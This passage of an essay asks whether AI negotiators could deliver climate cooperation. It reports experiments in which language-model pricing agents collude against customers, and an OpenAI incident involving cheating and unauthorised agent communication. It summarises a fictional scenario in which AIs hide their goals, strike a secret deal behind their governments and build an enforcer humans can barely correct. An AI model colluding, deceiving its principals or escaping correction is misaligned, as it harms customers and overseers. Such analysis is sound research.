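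| | If the firms compete | If they maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per firm | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Potential customers who buy nothing | 2% | 24% |

Each firm has an incentive to stop cooperating, much like a country in a climate treaty. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. Lee's demand formula implies that moving from the competitive price to the joint one earns the four firms about 0.48 more per round in total but costs their customers about 0.66, so the cooperation does more harm than good overall.

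The next table shows how much of the possible extra profit the firms captured in some of the markets, and how often their prices settled.

| Models setting the four prices | Share of the extra profit captured | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 20 |
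| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

The figure for GPT is negative because, in most runs, its prices drifted so far above the joint-profit level that too many customers stopped buying. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, the firms all charged 3.00 from the start and stayed there, each earning less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so AI systems can evidently regard an arrangement as cooperation even when it hurts everyone, including themselves.

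Models from different developers could cooperate. The markets shared by Gemini and Claude were the most collusive of all. Across all the mixed markets, firms captured an average of 31 per cent of the extra profit, compared with 40 per cent when all four used the same model, a difference that was not statistically significant. But cooperation almost disappeared when all four firms used different models, which is the case most like a summit where each country brings its own system.

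Gemini led prices upwards but earned less than the models that followed it. Its price was the highest both at the start and after prices settled, while its Claude or DeepSeek rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Members of Barrett's three-country treaty likewise gain less than the countries outside it. An AI negotiator that opened by offering a generous cut in emissions might be exploited in the same way.

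Lee also cites some evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Sellers can harm customers in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market between themselves without communicating. It also discusses work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that independently learn to exploit biases in the AI agents that customers use to shop.

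According to Lee, *Institutional AI* also found that an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but a ban in the agents' instructions did not. An explicit ban worked better in the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, possibly because an agent can tell when it is misreporting a die roll, whereas no single price is obviously collusive.

Cooperation among AI agents can therefore help everyone in the group and harm people outside it. It could also help outsiders by accident. Lee's firms would sell about 22 per cent less at the joint-profit price than at the competitive one, so if they sold coal, their collusion would lower emissions. But they would choose the most profitable price regardless of its effect on the climate, and people who depended on cheap power would pay more for it.

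### A scenario in which rival AIs make a deal

AI agents haven't yet settled a conflict between great powers, so any account of how they might is speculative. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts about AI, presents an argument about how rival AIs might reach a deal but no evidence that they would.

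The scenario ends with three AI systems in conflict. Elara-3 works for the United States government and shares its goals. Deep-2 has great influence over China's government. Agent-4 has persuaded more than a dozen other governments to run it on their computers. Deep-2 and Agent-4 secretly pursue their own goals and between them control many weapons.

Deep-2 and Agent-4 think they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and America's lead in computing power will soon reduce that chance. They would rather make a deal now. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but many people would die. Like the people it represents, it also prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

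The AIs agree that Elara-3 can do as it sees fit with Earth, and they divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

These shares have little to do with each side's chance of winning a war. A 10 per cent chance of getting everything is worth 10 per cent on average, so a settlement giving Deep-2 and Agent-4 slightly more than that would have been better for them than fighting. They get 75 per cent because Elara-3 is much more anxious to avoid a war. As Gawdat would expect, an AI that hates killing makes peace, but it concedes a lot because its opponents don't share its concern.

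The AIs still need a way to enforce the deal, because either side would break it if it became strong enough to win easily, and Elara-3 is improving fast. At first, governments enforce an arms-control treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and watching for hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. This is very expensive, so the three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, and over the following year the world manufactures chips that can run only Consensus-1. It enforces both the public treaty and the secret division of space.

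This goes further than the promises between programs that read each other, because Consensus-1 becomes the higher authority that climate treaties lack. Once it runs on most of the world's AI chips, a government can no longer escape the deal by replacing its negotiator. For the same reason, people would find it very hard to correct Consensus-1 if its designers had made a mistake. The AIs are only fairly certain that they have given it the goals they intended.

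People benefit in some ways, since they avoid a world war, keep Earth and enjoy rapid economic growth. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, and the White House accepts it. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their governments only about the arms-control treaty. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian ones, which learn too late that their AIs have betrayed them. These governments had handed important decisions to AI systems, as Gawdat expects all governments to do, and the systems negotiated in their own interests.

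The scenario depends on AI systems having lasting goals of their own and successfully hiding them. If Deep-2 had faithfully represented China, it would have had no reason to make a secret deal. The scenario's main author thinks the agreement could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he explored the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop the scenario, finds its events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises.

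### Whether better training would fix the problem

An optimist could argue that this behaviour results from how companies train AI today, and that better training would improve it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. The company found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, because the training reinforced them. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together.

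OpenAI has since changed its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In a test that OpenAI devised after the incident, the model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These are OpenAI's findings about its own models, and nobody yet knows how well the new training will work in unfamiliar situations.

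The reply is less convincing for price-fixing. The sellers' agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and the ones that colluded successfully did that. The harm came from instructions that ignored customers. An agent trained to charge less than it could would let down the firm it worked for, which might then switch to a different agent.

Better training also wouldn't necessarily produce the AI that Gawdat hopes for. OpenAI wants its models to stay within their task and permissions even when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. That would make them more reliable, but an army's AI trained this way would not try to arrange peace with the enemy without permission. Gawdat needs systems that break the rules together only when doing so is good for everyone else.

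An experiment could test whether training can produce such systems. Agents from several developers would work for rival principals and have a chance to communicate without permission. Working together would protect outsiders but lower the agents' own scores in some trials, and harm outsiders but raise the agents' scores in others. Gawdat's case would be stronger if the agents usually cooperated when it protected outsiders and refused when it harmed them, without being told to and in situations unlike their training. It would be stronger still if more capable models did this more reliably, because he expects benevolence to come with intelligence.

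People who favour faithful agents could settle for a simpler result, in which retrained agents that discover an unauthorised message board stay off it and tell a human about it.

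## From an agreement between machines to lower emissions

Suppose AI agents acting for nearly 200 governments agreed on a plan to cut emissions. Emissions would not fall until people accepted the plan and carried it out.

COP31, the climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ended without an agreed text. It is a recent case for considering what AI negotiators would have changed.

### How COP31 ended

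Turkey presided over the summit, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. They wanted to finish with a cover decision, a headline document summarizing what countries agree to politically, which they named the Antalya Pact. On 22 November, more than 44 hours after the scheduled close, the summit's president, Murat Kurum, told delegates that the pact did not have consensus. It was the longest COP in history, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal*.

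The final dispute was over the words "fossil fuels". At Dubai in 2023, countries had agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. The first draft of the Antalya Pact included a request that countries phase them out faster, but the organisers dropped this request on 19 November. The final draft referred to the Dubai outcome "in its entirety" without naming fossil fuels. It also called for much more carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from sources such as power stations.

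Ireland's climate minister rejected the draft on behalf of the European Union (EU). Britain, Norway, Panama and several small island states also objected. Winters and Bittle (2026) count more than 90 objecting nations in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'*.

Countries had adopted many other decisions separately, and those still stand, as do the Paris Agreement and the Dubai outcome. But anything that existed only in the pact was lost. Hindustan Times includes among these losses a work programme on mountains and glaciers, a road map for adaptation finance (money to help poorer countries cope with floods, droughts and rising seas) and a report on how to measure an earlier pledge to triple that finance.

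The pact needed consensus because countries have never agreed on a voting rule for these conferences. Consensus lets governments block a text, and they have often used that power to weaken agreements. In Antalya, governments that wanted stronger action used it to stop a text they considered too weak.

People disagree about who was to blame. Ireland's minister told the news agency AFP that oil states had "hijacked" the summit, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. They note that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weaknesses on finance.

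### What AI negotiators could have changed

If every government had sent a faithful AI agent with the same mandate as its human delegates, the agents would have started from positions like these. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) describes most of them.

| Government or group | Position at COP31 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No mention of fossil fuels |
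| Saudi Arabia | Include carbon capture, leave out fossil fuels |
| European Union | Name fossil fuels, offer no new finance |
| India | Wary of another global target imposed from above |
| African Group | A clear starting figure for the pledge to triple adaptation finance |

An AI agent could not have settled the dispute by writing more drafts, because no text could both name fossil fuels and leave them out. The organisers had already tried vague wording, which had worked in Dubai, but this time the EU was insisting that the text name fossil fuels.

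Trading one issue for another might have worked better. The EU could in principle have offered money for adaptation in return for the wording it wanted. But it had ruled out new finance before the talks began, so an agent that kept to its mandate could not have made that offer. The agent could have told ministers in Brussels that their mandate was blocking a possible deal and estimated what a different mandate would cost. The ministers would still have had to decide whether to change it, and Russia would still have needed a reason to give way.

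Misjudgement caused some of the trouble. When the final draft kept the language on carbon capture, some negotiators concluded that the organisers expected the EU to back down. The EU had seemed flexible because for years it had helped to build consensus by accepting weak deals. A year earlier, countries at COP30 in Brazil had adopted an agreement that also avoided naming fossil fuels, according to *COP30 wrap* (Hurley, Ainger and colleagues, 2025).

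An AI mediator would also have struggled to tell real limits from bluffs. But if the organisers had somehow known by 19 November that neither side would yield, they could have abandoned the cover decision, which the rules did not require, and moved its less controversial parts into separate decisions. Chatterjee and Kung report that a negotiator from a developing country suggested a declaration in the organisers' own name instead. The programme on mountains and glaciers might then have survived, unless some governments had accepted it only as part of a package.

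The summit also had too much to do, with 165 agenda items, according to Exame's *ONU promete reformar negociações climáticas após reconhecer 'resultados limitados' da COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung write that from Thursday until the early hours of Sunday, delegates received no new texts and the organisers did not consult several groups of developing countries. On the last weekend, delegates from Saudi Arabia, China, India and small island countries went to the organisers' office and demanded a meeting. AI agents could have consulted every group at once, translated each draft and shown each government what had changed.

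AI agents could also have settled a dispute about numbers. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported its demand on fossil fuels, while Chatterjee and Kung say that more than 100 developing countries did not. Fewer than 200 countries were at the talks, so at least 30 must have been included in both counts. Part of the confusion arose because some members of a bloc met the organisers alongside the EU without speaking for the rest of the bloc. A quick poll of agents would have produced a reliable figure, but the talks required consensus, so even the support of 130 countries would not have been enough.

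Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a dispute comes from overload or from opposed interests. Dozens of countries wanted the next reports from the UN's climate science panel to be ready before a global review of emission cuts in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, India and a few others wanted them in 2029. Gulf News' *Ministers clash over science and funding in final push for climate accord* reports that Saudi Arabia said developing countries needed more time to take part in the review process. If that was the real reason, AI tools that helped small delegations read and check the drafts could have removed the need for a delay, but they would not have helped if the aim was to keep the findings out of the 2028 review.

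After a meeting where ministers gave their views on the first draft, the French minister, Monique Barbut, said it had helped countries understand each other's positions but might not have advanced the negotiations.

The United States government was absent for the second year in a row, after President Donald Trump withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement and the wider talks. More than 120 American state, local and business leaders attended, but only as observers. An AI agent could not have negotiated in the government's place, because the government would not have been willing to be bound by the result.

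Ilana Seid, who chairs the Alliance of Small Island States, said the United States had been "incredibly persuasive" in earlier talks because of its size and power, according to La Nación's *Democrats from all levels attend UN climate talks*. An AI mediator could repeat American arguments, but it would not have the American market or budget to back them.

After the summit, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, proposed mostly organisational reforms. Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* explains that they include more continuity between successive hosts and contact with governments throughout the year. AI could help with both. Panama asked for a more radical change, a path towards decisions by simple majority. According to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*, Bowen pointed out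 that countries would have to agree by consensus to abolish the consensus rule.

Majority voting might have saved the EU's wording if the EU's count of supporters was right. But Russia and Saudi Arabia could have voted against the text and kept producing oil, so governments would still have had to act on it to lower emissions.

### What happens after a deal

Even if the EU had accepted the Antalya Pact, emissions might not have changed much. Hindustan Times describes the draft's energy targets as a menu from which no country had to choose. One target was to raise electricity's share of final energy use from about 23 per cent to 35 per cent by 2035. The draft did not require the electricity to come from clean sources, and coal and gas still generate about half of the world's power. Around 80 countries signed up to the same target outside the negotiations, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31*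 (2026), and they can pursue it without anyone else's consent.

A binding treaty would demand more of governments, and more people would have a chance to stop it.

| Stage | Who can stop it | Authority an AI system would need to prevent that |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the text | Any determined group of governments | Power to bind governments without their consent |
| Ratifying and funding it | Legislatures and finance ministries | Power to make law, tax and spend |
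| Replacing plants and vehicles | Companies, courts, local authorities and households | Power to close plants, issue permits and restrict purchases |
| Keeping to it for decades | Voters and the governments they elect | Power to refuse the orders of a new government |

The United States has often failed to ratify agreements it negotiated. In 1997 its Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones. The government signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never asked the Senate to ratify it. In 2016 President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which made it easier for Trump to withdraw twice. An AI negotiator could design terms that don't need a hostile legislature's approval, but such terms are usually easier for the next leader to abandon.

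Countries also find it harder to deliver money than to promise it. In 2024, they agreed to eventually provide developing nations with $1.3 trillion a year, but those nations received about $137 billion that year, according to NHPR's *Climate change talks fall apart in final hours over fossil fuels* (2026). The promise isn't broken yet, because the target is for later years. But annual funding would have to grow more than ninefold to meet it, and governments would have to find their share in their budgets. Earlier in 2026, countries asked for $2.8 billion to help with damage from climate change, when only $342 million was available.

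Replacing equipment takes time even when nobody objects. Suppose a country's cars last 15 years and owners replace one-fifteenth of them each year. If every new car were electric from tomorrow, two-thirds of the cars on the road would still burn fuel after five years. To go faster, the government would have to pay people to scrap working cars or make those cars expensive to drive. Raising the cost of driving can provoke strong opposition. In 2018, weeks of protests by the "yellow vests" led the French government to cancel a planned rise in fuel tax that parliament had already approved.

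AI systems could help a great deal with the practical work. They could plan power lines, predict where a grid will need batteries, and check permit applications that now wait months for an official. None of that requires authority over anyone. But if residents go to court to stop a power line, an AI system would need a judge's powers to overrule them.

Later governments can then reverse what earlier ones did. The Trump administration rolled back limits on climate pollution and cut funding for wind power, solar power and electric cars. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) reports that Canada relaxed its rules to encourage oil drilling in Alberta. Even governments that stay in the Paris Agreement can do less than it calls for. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) notes that most countries submitted their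 latest climate plans late and that the plans together fall short of the agreement's goals.

An AI system could prevent these reversals only by refusing instructions from an elected government, and it could not easily refuse only those that weaken climate policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some of them told delegates in Antalya that climate policy would return to the agenda. A system built to protect existing policy from new governments would have protected Trump's rollbacks too, if his administration had installed it. To protect only good climate policy, it would have to judge for itself which policies were good.

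Together, the powers in the table are those of a government. Gawdat's version of the proposal therefore needs machines to hold these powers as well as negotiate with each other. In the more modest versions, people keep the powers, so success depends on whether they would approve terms that a machine had written.

### Whether people would accept a machine's terms

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on political disagreements between ordinary people. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead people to agreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described the results in a 2024 paper in Science, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

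Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question about British public policy. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then used those predictions to choose a statement with broad support. The members criticised it, and the machine wrote a revised version.

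The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and found the machine's clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process, and the results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms while still reflecting the majority view.

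A preference of 56 to 44 is fairly small, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members also gave up nothing by agreeing, since none of them had to close a coal mine, explain a tax to voters or answer to a government. The experiment suggests that an AI system can write a fair summary of a disagreement, which would have been useful in Antalya, where several countries complained about how the organisers handled the drafts. It didn't test whether people would accept a bill that the system had divided between them.

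People may also object to an AI mediator before they see what it produces. In a 2025 study, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about public discussions in which either people or AI systems did tasks such as moderating. Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did these tasks, and they expected a worse discussion. The reaction was weaker among people who thought AI would benefit society. The two studies are compatible, because people can like a statement after reading it and still distrust the process that produced it.

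Governments might be more suspicious than citizens. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels, deforestation* attributes the bad temper of the talks partly to concerns about national sovereignty and a fear of solutions imposed from above. Terms proposed by a machine built by an American or Chinese company could worsen that fear.

The most serious objection is to a settlement that countries cannot refuse. Somebody has to decide who pays for cutting emissions, and no calculation can settle that without a view of what is fair. Suppose country A has emitted 800 units over its history and now emits 10 a year, while country B has emitted 200 and now emits 30 a year. If they divide a bill of 100 by past emissions, A pays 80 and B pays 20. If they divide it by current emissions, A pays 25 and B pays 75. A more intelligent system would still have to choose a rule.

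Countries argued about this in Antalya. The draft acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon dioxide the world could emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. India's representative asked whose emissions those were. According to Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, the Saudi negotiator said that Arab nations had caused less than 2 per cent of historical emissions and that wealthy industrial countries should bear most of the responsibility. Panama's climate minister wanted China and the oil producers to contribute as well. If an AI system imposed one of these rules, the people who had to pay would have no say in the choice and could not vote out whoever made it.

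Supporters of a machine settlement can reply that the present process also imposes outcomes on countries without their consent, since a country can lose its coast because others could not agree. Fiji's climate minister told AFP that "our countries are sinking". Jamaica had a tropical storm and two major hurricanes in five years, and its environment minister said the country did not create the problem. The first draft of the pact would have set a target of $120 billion a year for adaptation, well below the $305 billion that the UN estimates developing countries need, but the organisers dropped even that target.

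That reply is a good argument against the present process, but it doesn't show that the most exposed countries would do better under a machine. Consensus is one of their few sources of power. The Marshall Islands, which has a few tens of thousands of people, helped reject a text that Saudi Arabia was willing to accept. Fiji's chief negotiator, Sivendra Michael, still considers the process vital for holding countries to their earlier commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?*. A fair AI system might give these countries more than they could win themselves, but they would have to trust whoever chose its definition of fairness.

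A mediator whose proposals everyone can reject avoids most of this objection. It could show each country how much it would pay under several rules, and governments could use these figures to argue about the rules. It would also leave every country with the same veto it had in Antalya.

### Making clean technology cheaper

AI could also lower emissions by making clean technology cheap enough that countries choose it without a treaty. In the 100-country game, abatement costs each country 2.5. If the cost fell below 1, each country would abate in its own interest, without negotiation, punishment or trust in a machine. At a cost of 0.9, each would end up with 99.1.

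A smaller fall in cost would not help in that game and could do harm. At a cost of 1.5, a country still wouldn't abate on its own. By Barrett's rule, the treaty would shrink from three members to two, because two would now be enough to make abatement worthwhile. The total gain to the world would fall from 292.5 to 197. The last part of a fall in cost can therefore matter more than the first, although the change would be more gradual among real countries, because abatement would pay for itself in some long before others.

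Parts of the energy system have already reached that point. After war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, countries in Asia and Africa moved faster towards solar power, batteries and electric vehicles and relied less on oil and gas, though they were not following a climate agreement. The Korea Times cites an estimate that the clean energy equipment China exported in one year will prevent 257 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year once buyers install it, about as much as France emits. Chris Dodwell of Impax Asset Management told the newspaper that COP decisions no longer had much effect on investment, because "the economics have taken over".

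AI could speed this up by finding better materials for batteries and solar cells, although people still have to test the materials and build the factories. Existing AI applications could also save energy, for example by adjusting a building's heating or a furnace's settings. *Energy and AI*, an April 2025 report by the International Energy Agency, estimated that if industries adopted such applications widely, they could cut emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 5 per cent of the total from energy. The agency warned that nothing yet ensured such wide adoption, and that people might use some of the savings to consume more.

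AI also uses electricity. The IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. It estimated the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising by 2035 to 300 million in its main scenario and 500 million in a faster-growth scenario. The possible savings are several times larger, but they depend on thousands of companies changing how they work, while the data centres are being built regardless.

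Cheaper technology also has limits. If electricity cost $70 per megawatt-hour from a new coal plant and $45 from new solar panels with batteries, nobody would build the coal plant. But an existing coal plant might need only $30 per megawatt-hour for fuel and wages, so its owner would keep it running until clean electricity cost less than that or the government closed the plant. Steel, cement, aviation and farming also have fewer cheap clean alternatives than power stations do.

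Oil exporters would lose from cheap clean energy, whatever its effect on the climate. Sweden's chief negotiator, Mattias Frumerie, thought they were blocking so much in Antalya partly because they could see the transition accelerating. Although they can veto text at a COP, they cannot stop other countries from buying solar panels. Island states such as Fiji will still need outside money for sea defences, even if solar panels are cheap.
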